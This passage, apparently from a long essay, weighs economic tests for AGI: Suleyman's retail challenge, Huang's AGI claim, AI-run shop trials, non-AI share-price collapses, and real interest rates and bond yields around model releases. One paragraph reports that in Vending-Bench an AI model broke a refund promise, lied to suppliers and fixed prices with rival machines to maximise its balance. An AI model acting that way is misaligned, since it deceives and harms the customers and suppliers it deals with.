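| April 2026 | The companies' announcement | A declaration has no stated role | Nobody needs to | Nothing in the published terms |

OpenAI made its AGI claim for GPT-6 Astra a little over four months after the last of these changes. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's revenue share at risk. The claim did not affect payments between the companies under the published 2026 terms, so it was much easier for OpenAI to make and Microsoft had much less reason to dispute it.

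### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a smaller test in 2023. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to research the market, design a product, negotiate with manufacturers, arrange delivery and run the advertising. A person could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

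Suleyman proposed this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage between today's systems and AGI at which an AI can pursue a complicated goal in the real world with little supervision. He did not offer it as a test of AGI, though some people cite it as a threshold for AGI.

It does test things that exams leave out, such as whether an AI can recover when a supplier fails to deliver. It also has a definite pass mark. The trouble with a single attempt is luck. Suppose an AI with no business sense makes only fair bets, in which it neither gains nor loses on average, until it has either $1 million or nothing. If its chance of reaching $1 million is q, then

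q × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

so q is 10%. One such AI in ten would pass. Retail is not a casino, but spending the whole $100,000 on one toy that might become a craze is not so different.

A fair tester would count every attempt. If ten AIs start with $100,000 each, and one ends with $1 million while the other nine lose everything, the group has only broken even. A company that ran all ten attempts in private could truthfully announce only the successful one.

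The test would also become harder as AI improved. The first AI to spot a gap in the market for garden lamps might make a tenfold return. If 10,000 equally able AIs spotted it in the same week, they would undercut each other until hardly any profit was left, and most would fail.

### Huang's company that need not last

In March 2026, Lex Fridman set the bar a thousand times higher when he asked Jensen Huang about an AI starting and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said this was already possible, but pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last. He imagined an AI agent creating a small app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before the business folded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

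Huang's example makes his claim much weaker than "we've achieved AGI" suggests. He was describing something an AI might be able to do, and he did not name a company in which one had done it. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion, but many fads would earn as much. Huang's company would also close before its AI had to do much of the work that takes up most of a chief executive's time, such as keeping customers, replacing staff and surviving a rival's better product.

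Taking in $1 billion is also different from being worth $1 billion. Buyers pay for the profits they expect in the future, so an app that everyone knew would shut down by the summer would be worth very little, however much it had already sold. A start-up with no sales can be valued at $1 billion if one investor pays $10 million for 1% of its shares. An AI could therefore pass Fridman's test by impressing investors, without ever serving a customer.

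### What AI shopkeepers have earned

Actual trials of AI-run businesses have been much smaller. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The AI chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the AI only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and once told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, although nearly all its customers were employees. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the AI to run such a business, so the AI clearly failed by the standard of Benjamin Mann's hiring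 trial.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. People could still talk the AI into bad ideas. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, until someone pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away much of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

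Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which has no pranksters and lets researchers compare models. In its second edition, an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 is older than any of the models in the July results of the Remote Labor Index, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

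Opus 4.6 multiplied its money sixteenfold, a larger multiple than Suleyman asked for. But it started with $500, compared with his $100,000, and one vending machine can sell far more than $500 worth of snacks in a year. Turning $100,000 into $1.6 million at the same rate would take 200 machines in equally good places, or a different business.

Some of the profit also came from bad behaviour. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and agreed on prices with competing machines. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Withholding a refund raises that balance just as a sale does, so a higher profit does not always mean that the model is better at running a shop.

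### Profit without generality, and generality without profit

Large profits alone don't show that a company has built AGI. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned $161 billion in 2022, mostly because it owns a great deal of oil that is cheap to extract. A profit threshold would therefore have to count only profit that comes from an AI system, which makes company accounts much less useful as a test. An AI company's profits also depend on its brand, sales staff, data centres and customers' habits, and its accounts don't show how much the software contributed.

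Profits that clearly come from software can still come from narrow software. The Medallion fund, which belongs to the American firm Renaissance Technologies, trades using computer models that look for patterns in market prices. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm puts its trading profits since 1988 at more than $100 billion. The software did not earn this money alone, because the firm's mathematicians kept improving the models. But a program that did the same by itself would meet a $100 billion threshold even if it could do nothing except trade. The Decoder's version of the 2023 clause, which also requires the system to outperform humans at most valuable work, would exclude such a program. Under that version, whether the program is AGI depends on the Charter's definition, and the $100 billion requirement can only delay the announcement.

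A generally able system could also earn very little. Its owner's yearly profit, before fixed costs, is

(p − c) × q,

where p is the price of an hour of its work, c is the cost of running it for that hour, and q is the number of hours sold. Suppose the system costs $2 an hour to run and customers buy 10 billion hours a year.

| Market | Price per hour | What customers pay | Owner's profit before fixed costs |
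|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $12.00 | $120 billion | $100 billion |
| Many sellers with equally good systems | $2.10 | $21 billion | $1 billion |

The system and the work are identical in both rows. Competition has moved $99 billion from the owner to the customers, who would probably gain even more by buying extra hours at the lower price. Changing "has generated" to "capable of generating" doesn't solve the problem, because how much a system can earn depends on who else sells a similar system.

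OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping its profit caps. In a 2025 statement quoted in the discussion thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, it said the caps had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The $100 billion test also suited a world with one dominant company, because if several companies had AGI, each of them might never make that much from it.

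People do badly on these tests too. A competent bookkeeper with $100,000 and a few free months would almost certainly not turn it into $1 million, and hardly anyone has founded a company worth $1 billion. The few who have done so usually hired other people to do most of the work, but Fridman's test requires the AI to run the company itself. An AI with the full mental range of a well-educated adult would therefore most likely fail both Suleyman's test and Fridman's. Passing would be evidence of commercial talent or good luck, which most generally intelligent people don't have.

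## A collapse in the value of firms outside AI

Another possible test for AGI uses the value of non-AI firms rather than the profits of an AI company. Non-AI firms are those whose profits do not come from making AI models or the chips and data centres they run on. If an AI company could do whatever any other company does, investors should expect the others to lose their customers, and should stop paying much for their shares. A collapse in the value of non-AI firms would then show that AGI existed or was near.

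Nobody seems to have proposed in print that a collapse in the value of firms outside AI could serve as a test for AGI. *pottedrosepetal's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, comes close by mentioning the possibility of "a huge market crash when most economic value is concentrated" in one or two companies, or in unlisted ones. But it also mentions that shares might soar instead, and it doesn't suggest using a crash to recognise AGI.

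The test is therefore an inference. It fits best with what the AI researcher Andrew Critch called a "fully general tech company" in 2022. This is a company that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort, if its board and chief executive agreed to try. Critch predicted that the first one would appear between 2027 and 2033. He distinguished such companies from AGI, which he defined by human cognitive abilities, and thought that either could come first. A company has staff, money and buildings as well as software, so it might become fully general with AI that falls short of AGI. Even a test that identified these companies perfectly would therefore be only an indicator of AGI.

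For AGI to cause the collapse, AI companies must be able to enter every industry, and they must want to. They must keep the gains themselves, instead of losing them to customers or to existing firms that use AI. The firms they compete with must own nothing scarce that protects them, such as land, licences, brands or mines. Investors must also foresee all this. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that AGI causes a collapse is only about 33% (0.8^5).

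### Pricing a rival that arrives in ten years

Investors buy a share for its future dividends, so its price should equal the discounted value of all of them. If next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at a yearly rate g for ever, and investors require a yearly return of r, the sum comes to

price = D / (r − g),

provided that r is larger than g. With r at 5% and g at 2%, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth $33.33. The first ten years of dividends account for only $8.39 of that. If investors became certain that an AI company would take the firm's whole business after ten years, the price should fall by 75% now, before the firm has lost a single customer.

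This sensitivity to the distant future is the best argument for the test. Critch's company can lead any industry it picks, but not necessarily all of them at once. Suppose there are 60 industries and it can take over only three a year, in random order, so the last ones survive for nearly 20 years. The average firm's shares should still lose about 77% of their value as soon as investors understand that this will happen.

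Unfortunately, other changes can cause similar falls.

| What changes | r | g | Price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2% | $33.33 | None |
| A rival takes the whole business after ten years | 5% | 2% until then | $8.39 | 75% |
| Interest rates rise by eight percentage points | 13% | 2% | $9.09 | 73% |
| In a panic, investors demand two points more for risk | 7% | 2% | $20.00 | 40% |
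| A long slump stops dividends from growing | 5% | 0% | $20.00 | 40% |

The rise in interest rates cuts the price by almost as much as the rival does, although the firm keeps all its customers and its profits are unchanged.

AGI could itself raise interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Non-AI shares might then collapse because of AGI even if no AI company had taken business from them. But they might not fall at all if faster growth also raised the growth of their dividends. With dividend growth at 10% and r at 13%, a share would again be worth $33.33. The post *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* says it is "not obvious" whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower share prices. One reply accepts this for shares in general but argues that chip companies would plausibly do better than the average investment.

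*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who calls shares "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things." Halperin points out that higher interest rates would reduce the present value of Nvidia's future profits too, so real AGI could make even Nvidia's shares fall.

Government bonds can help to tell the causes apart. A large rise in interest rates also lowers the price of existing long-term government bonds, whose payments don't depend on firms surviving competition from AI. If non-AI shares collapsed while bond prices held steady, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation. A panic is harder to rule out at the time, because investors would sell the same shares whether they were panicking about AI or right about it.

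### Reasons to stay out, and assets that AI can't copy

An AI company may choose not to enter an industry even if it could. Critch's company still counts as fully general if it stays out of an industry to avoid regulators or a risk to public health. It may also stay out because it has better uses for its computing power. Airlines need planes and crews and earn thin margins, so an AI company might earn more by selling software to every airline than by competing with them.

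But the threat of entry alone can harm existing firms. An airline that keeps its fares low to discourage an AI rival loses profit even if the rival never enters the market. The condition that AI companies must want to enter is therefore a little too strict, because it is enough that existing firms have to act as if AI companies might enter.

Scarce assets offer better protection. However intelligent its AI, a rival can't mine copper that someone else owns, and the owner's profits could rise if new data centres need more of it. The Economist's *Markets churning fast beneath surface* reported that investors were already rushing to buy "HALO" (heavy assets, low obsolescence) shares in early 2026. Energy and commodity producers, utilities and companies selling basic consumer goods gained from the rush.

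A licence protects its owner from competition only while customers can't get the same service from someone without one. *The Collapse of Terminal Value*, an essay on how investors value businesses with an uncertain future, gives the example of New York taxi medallions, the permits that let cabs pick up passengers in the street. Their price fell from over $1 million to under $100,000 because ride-hailing companies, using a phone app rather than AGI, began to carry passengers without them.

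AGI could therefore leave the value of much of the non-AI stock market intact, or even raise it. A more careful test would track only companies that sell office work and own little else, such as accountants, consultants and some software makers. It would miss fewer cases of AGI than a test that also requires mines and utilities to lose value. But it would give more false positives, because an AI that could do only office work might reduce the value of the same companies.

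### Who keeps the gains from AI

Suppose an accounting firm's clients pay it $10 million a year and the work costs it $8 million. AI then cuts that cost to $3 million, not counting the cost of the AI itself. The saving is $5 million, however it is divided.

| What happens | Clients pay | Accounting firm's profit | AI company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10m | $2m | Nothing |
| Only this firm uses AI, and AI companies compete to supply it | $10m | $6.5m | $0.5m |
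| All accounting firms use AI and cut their fees | $5m | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| A single AI company can charge what it likes | $10m | $1m | $6m |
| The AI company takes over the clients | $9m | Nothing | $6m, after the other costs |

The AI is equally good in every case, but the accounting firm's profit may more than triple or disappear. Its share price mostly reflects the level of competition among accountants and among AI companies.

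When all the accountants cut their fees, their profits fall by a quarter even though the AI company gets only $500,000. Their clients keep the savings, and many of those clients are non-AI firms, such as builders and hotels. Shares in accounting firms could then fall while shares in hotels rise. For all non-AI firms to lose value together, the savings would have to go to AI companies, or to households through lower prices.

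Halperin doubts that AI companies will keep much profit, because rivalry between the leading labs might make them resemble the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. But one company with a long lead could set prices like the single supplier in the example. This test, like the $100 billion profit threshold, would therefore detect AGI more easily if one company had it than if five did.

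Existing firms may also benefit because AI needs machines and buildings to work with. In the model in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), AI does tasks that workers used to do, which amounts to a larger supply of labour. More labour makes ordinary machines and buildings more useful, so investment in them grows along with investment in AI. Wages also rise, although workers get a smaller share of income. The model treats all owners of capital as one group, so it can't show how AI companies and other firms would divide the profits, but it gives a reason why the other firms' assets might become more valuable.

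### The software sell-off of 2026

In February 2026 investors acted as though part of the market were about to collapse in this way. Anthropic had released a tool for legal work, such as reviewing contracts, in a four-paragraph announcement. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, reported that the software shares in one widely followed fund lost almost $1 trillion in value in seven days. Shares in the London Stock Exchange Group and the Indian outsourcing companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services also fell.

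Investors were worried less about contracts than about what other work AI might take over next. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wrote that "tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance." This is close to the reasoning behind the test, because it treats success at one kind of office work as a sign that AI will soon do the others. Yet neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce, both leading software companies, had missed its profit forecasts or told investors that it was losing customers to AI. Some people were also selling because prices had already dropped, according to Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson.

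The S&P 500's software index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low (Jose 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). If fear of AI rivals caused the whole fall, and the discount rate r was 5% and the growth rate g was 2%, investors were giving roughly a 35% chance to the complete loss of these businesses in ten years. About 75% of their value would come from profits after that point, and 0.35 × 75% is about 26%. A risk of that size is serious for these companies, but it is far from a belief that AGI was about to replace them.

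The fear did not bring down the market as a whole either. When The Economist examined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, early in 2026, it was almost exactly where it had been at the end of 2025. Gains for HALO companies and makers of AI hardware had offset the losses. But options prices implied a wider divergence between individual shares than they had during 98% of the previous decade. Investors were sorting companies into winners and losers, and their worries had reached businesses as different as trucking and commercial property.

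By March the worry was known as the "scare trade". Bloomberg's *AI's Threat to Entire Firms Is Driving the New Scare Trade* (2026) describes it as the fear that whole businesses, and not only their employees, would be "thrown out of work". It has precedents in the 1990s, when information technology made many travel agents, stockbrokers, classified advertisers and video rental shops redundant. These precedents are a reason to doubt the test, because the internet ruined whole industries, and their investors, without being intelligent.

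One cause of the alarm was a widely read scenario from Citrini Research. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reproduces a passage in which companies lay off workers, and the companies' profits and share prices rise. Consumer spending starts to weaken only later, as former office workers have to take lower-paid jobs. In such a world, non-AI firms could do well at first and then suffer because their customers had become poorer, even if no AI company had competed with them.

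The scenario had the S&P 500 approaching 8,000 by October 2026. The real index closed above 7,800 for the first time that month (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*). But payroll records up to June showed nothing like the scenario's wave of layoffs. The index can evidently reach the same level in very different economies.

The Clark Center, which polls economists, asked its panel of finance experts about a milder possibility than AGI. It told them to suppose that AI caused a productivity boom in services over the next five years, and asked whether this would substantially reduce the current stock market value of firms with a large share of white-collar employees. Weighted by the experts' confidence in their answers, the results were:

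| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Agree | 10% |
| Uncertain | 61% |
| Disagree | 21% |
| Strongly disagree | 8% |

Most did not take a side, but those who did rejected the idea by almost three to one. The uncertainty makes sense, because the accounting example shows that a boom could either raise or destroy such firms' profits. Anil Kashyap, one of the Center's economists, thought Citrini had large organisations changing far too quickly. He invited anyone who works in one to "ask yourself whether your firm could pivot that quickly". His objection applies to companies adopting AI, but a new AI rival would not have to wait for them to reorganise.

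Software shares began to recover in late June. Jose reports that on 6 October the software index reached its highest level since November 2025 and was up 5% for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%. Adam Turnquist, a strategist at LPL Financial, said AI had been "more of an enabler" for many software companies than a disruptor. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, had already called the sell-off a "misguided panic" and pointed to Salesforce, IBM and the travel company Booking as firms thriving with AI.

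But the recovery was uneven. By late November, Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30% for the year, and Intuit, which sells tax and bookkeeping software, was down 58%, according to هيربرت (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language article from the *Financial Times*. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89%. Investors had come to believe that large customer bases and private data would protect some firms. Kristina Hooper of the investment company Man Group called the year a guessing game and said markets did not know who the winners and losers would be.

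The February sell-off looks like a false signal that AGI had arrived, though it could still prove right as a forecast about particular companies. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software firms.

### AI's share of the market and the value of the rest

Headlines about AI "taking over" the stock market usually refer to AI companies' share of its total value. That share can grow while other firms gain value, and it can stay the same when they collapse. For example, if AI companies are worth $20 trillion and all other listed companies $40 trillion, the AI share is one third, and it would still be one third if both groups lost half their value.

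| What happens | AI companies | Other companies | AI share | Change in value of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20tn | $40tn | 33% | None |
| AI companies triple in value | $60tn | $40tn | 60% | None |
| AI companies triple and the others gain as well | $60tn | $60tn | 50% | Up 50% |
| Investors expect AI companies to replace the others | $20tn | $10tn | 67% | Down 75% |
| Interest rates rise and everything falls | $5tn | $10tn | 33% | Down 75% |

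Only the last column is relevant to the proposed test. The AI share can also jump when a private AI company goes public. If one worth $5 trillion did so at the starting point, the share would rise from 33% to 38% overnight, though no company's value had changed. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic went public in November 2026. The opposite problem arises when the main winners stay private, because listed companies then lose value without a visible gain elsewhere.

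An economic model by Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, shows how far the two measures can separate. It divides the economy into an AI sector and a non-AI sector, each with output

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where z is the sector's productivity and K its capital. Occasional booms multiply z in the AI sector and leave it unchanged in the other.

Wachter and Wachter estimated the size of a boom from the investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. These companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. AI productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment expected from 2024 to 2027. The model allows for up to two more booms of the same size by 2030. The AI sector ends up with between 8% and 39% of the economy.

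Non-AI output does not fall in any of these scenarios. If the economy starts at 100, with the AI sector producing about 3, the most extreme scenario raises the total to about 158. The AI sector then produces 61 and everyone else still produces 97. But the model assumes that non-AI output stays constant. It has no mechanism for AI companies to take customers from other firms, so it can't test whether AGI would destroy those firms. It does show that a large rise in AI's share of output is not evidence that AGI has done so.

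Share prices in the model can change even where output does not. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the possibility of further booms would raise the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point, which by itself would cut the price in the dividend example by 14%. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares would rise by about three points. If both increases applied in full to non-AI firms, the price would fall by 54%. The fall would probably be smaller, because the extra return compensates investors for uncertainty about AI booms, and non-AI firms have no booms in this model.

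Share prices in late 2026 do not show a collapse. *Why ‘equal weight’ S&P 500 funds are having a moment* (Estrada, 2026) reported in August that funds holding the same amount of every S&P 500 company had gained almost 16% that year, more than the ordinary index. The ordinary index weights each company by its market value, so Nvidia counts for far more than a regional bank.

In early October, Marketplace's *The stock market gap between AI and everything else is growing* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had set 27 records that year but looked "less sunny" without AI and technology companies. By 21 October the median company in the index was about 15% below its own peak, according to EconoTimes' *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak* (2026). Randall connected the weakness outside AI with high interest rates, which could depress those shares even if no investor feared competition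 from AI.

The gap then began to narrow, as AI shares fell by more than 13% in October while the S&P 500 without AI companies gained 8% and reached a record, according to figures from the Kobeissi Letter in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). An index can reach a record while its median company is well below its peak, because companies peak at different times and a few large ones can lift the total.

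The ordinary index did not show these movements. *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high* (Choe, 2026) reports that the index was that close to its record on 28 October even though most of its shares had fallen that day. Gains in Broadcom, Nvidia and other AI companies had offset those falls. In November the same companies pulled the index down. Chip shares lost more than 10% for the second month in a row, which had not happened since 2008, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). The whole index fell to more than 10% below its October record before rebounding strongly in the last week of the month, according to *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (Associated Press, 2026).

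On 4 December, Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was down 1.5% and Nvidia 8.1%, although more shares in the index had risen than fallen. Investors doubted that AI would bring in enough profit to pay for the chips and data centres. Such doubts are weak evidence about the technology, since in Caballero's model AI can be real and useful even when the peak prices of AI shares prove too high.

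By this test, share prices did not support the claims made for GPT-6 Astra. Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, and non-AI shares rose to a record in October. If investors had believed him and accepted the argument that AGI ruins other companies, those shares should have plunged in the weeks after his announcement. Investors may have thought Huang was wrong or that other companies would gain from AGI, and the prices alone can't show which.

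## Interest rates as a sign that markets expect AGI

Real interest rates may show more clearly than share prices whether investors expect AGI. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a bond that pays 5% when people expect prices to rise by 2% has a real rate of about 3%. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield is a real rate that anyone can look up.

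In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using real interest rates to test whether markets expect AGI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what people know.) People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. So if investors expected AI to soon enrich or exterminate humanity, long-term real rates should be high. In early 2023 they were low. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong.

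Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. An AI could have the full range of human abilities without doing either.

### The formula

The paper starts from a standard result in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

- r is the real interest rate over some period.
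- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future. It includes the chance that they will not be alive.
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption, which measures how much people dislike living modestly now and lavishly later.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $55,000 next year. If θ is 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so an extra dollar next year is worth 50/55 as much to the bookkeeper as one today. Savings have to grow by 10% to make up for that, and by roughly another 1% if ρ is 1%. The bookkeeper will therefore save an extra dollar only if the real interest rate is at least about 11%.

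| Growth | Real rate if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Economists usually put θ between 0.5 and 5, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the interest rate. But even with θ at 0.5, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds four percentage points to the rate.

A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about five points to ρ, so with 2% growth and θ at 1, the real rate would be about 8%. Growth of 7% without that risk would give the same rate. Other prices could help distinguish extinction risk from fast growth. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that if investors expected AI to kill everyone, productive assets would lose value and goods people can enjoy right away would cost more.

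### Distant dates and modest odds

A long-term rate reflects average growth over the whole life of the bond. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for 20 years, after which AGI raises it. The 10-year rate would not change at all under the formula. The 30-year rate would, but by how much depends heavily on how sure investors are. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, it would be:

| Chance investors give to AGI in 20 years | 30-year real rate if growth then rises to 10% | If growth then rises to 30% |
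|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 5.7% | 12.3% |

A one-in-five chance of explosive growth makes little difference to interest rates, because people still save for the more likely case in which they will not be rich and will need the money. So a 30-year real rate of 3% is strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within 20 years, but only weak evidence that they rule it out.

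Like share prices, real interest rates reflect what investors expect, not whether AGI exists, so they can rise too early. They could also stay low after a laboratory has built AGI if investors haven't heard about it or don't recognise it. If investors had foreseen AGI for years, rates might not move on the day it arrived. And if AGI didn't raise growth, this signal might never appear.

### Evidence that real rates follow growth

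Earlier studies found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and his co-authors think this is partly because researchers measured real rates badly. Most bonds pay a fixed sum whatever happens to prices, so researchers had to estimate expected inflation, often from past inflation. In September 2023 this method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

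Chow and colleagues instead compared inflation-linked bonds with professional forecasts of growth over ten years. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the 10-year real rate was 0.6 to 0.65 points higher. Expected growth accounted for 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In a larger sample of 89 countries that included ordinary bonds, the rate was only 0.19 points higher for each additional point of expected growth, which explained only about 1% of the variation.

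They trust comparisons of changes more than comparisons of levels. In the comparisons of changes, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. At that average, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add about four points to real rates. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because they excluded cases where the growth forecast had moved by more than half a point between surveys.

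High real rates have also tended to precede fast growth in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. This evidence is weaker than it looks in a chart, because even the longest series, Britain's, starts in 1985 and so covered fewer than two non-overlapping 20-year periods by 2022.

The evidence that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner comes mostly from studies of individuals. In one study that Chow and colleagues cite, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In another, from Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more. These results support the basic mechanism, but they can't show how a whole population would behave if it expected extinction.

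### Huang's announcement in September 2026

Jensen Huang declared on X on Sunday 6 September that AGI had arrived, in response to news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had deleted an earlier post that put the number of chips at 300,000. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, called the announcement Huang's most provocative statement of the AI boom. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

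Monday was a holiday, so American investors first reacted on Tuesday. Roytburg reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. SoftBank, which depends heavily on OpenAI's success, gained 2%. Nvidia had fallen 0.3% after Huang's claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in March.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought investors were responding to Astra itself, because it put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. Companies that depend on OpenAI gained, and traders sold Nvidia to pay for those shares. This explanation is plausible, but CoreWeave's shares often jump. On 12 November they rose 13% by late morning in a rally across AI infrastructure companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together* (2026).

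Halperin gave Roytburg further reasons to distrust share prices as a sign of AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, so no share index included them. Fear of extinction or cyberattacks could also lower share prices while hope raised them. The 2023 paper adds that a government might seize a company that built transformative AI, leaving its shareholders with nothing. Real interest rates avoid some of these problems because they should rise with either hope or fear, regardless of who collects the profits.

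His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds roughly one point to real rates. If investors had taken Astra as a sign that 10% growth was imminent, real rates should have risen by several points, but they hardly moved. The government sold 30-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.973% on 20 August, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). On 24 September, after Astra's release and Huang's post, the yield was about 2.95%, according to Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*.

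Investors could have accepted Huang's claim without expecting 10% growth, and so without moving real rates, because he meant something modest by AGI. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he repeated the claim at the All-In Summit and gave a self-driving car as an example. He said he needs the car to drive, not to make him an omelette.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

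A single announcement is a small sample, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for a pattern across many. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

They tracked the yields of US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They included the days before because outsiders sometimes get access to a model before the public does. Many of these periods overlap, so they used a regression to add up the effects of neighbouring releases. They then repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often chance would produce a similar result.

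Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the fall lasted about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. Over 15 trading days on either side, random dates produced a result this extreme only about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. Over the full 30 days, they did so about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance with much confidence.

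Halperin thinks the falls in yields suggest that new models have disappointed investors on average. However, Andrews and Farboodi also looked at how forecasts on Metaculus, a site where people predict future events, changed around each release. The typical forecast date for the arrival of AGI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier. This seems to count against Halperin's explanation, because investors would have to be disappointed by the same models that made forecasters expect AGI sooner.

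A simple version of the Ramsey argument also gives implausibly large numbers. If θ is 2, each release would have had to lower expected yearly growth by 0.049 points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have had to reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi are sceptical of the assumptions behind these figures. The falls in yields can't all have been permanent unless something else more than offset them. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would total three points, but the 30-year real yield was 2.61% in December 2025, just below its May high of 2.62%, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2025).

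### How good news about AI could lower yields

Alternatively, investors may expect growth, but not for everyone. Suppose a bookkeeper and an AI investor each spend $50,000 a year, and both expect AI to cut the bookkeeper's spending to $45,000 and raise the investor's to $75,000. Average spending grows by 20%, which would imply a real rate of 21%. But the bookkeeper is eager to save and would accept a rate of about −9%. If the investor can't or won't borrow much, the bookkeeper's wish to save pulls the rate down.

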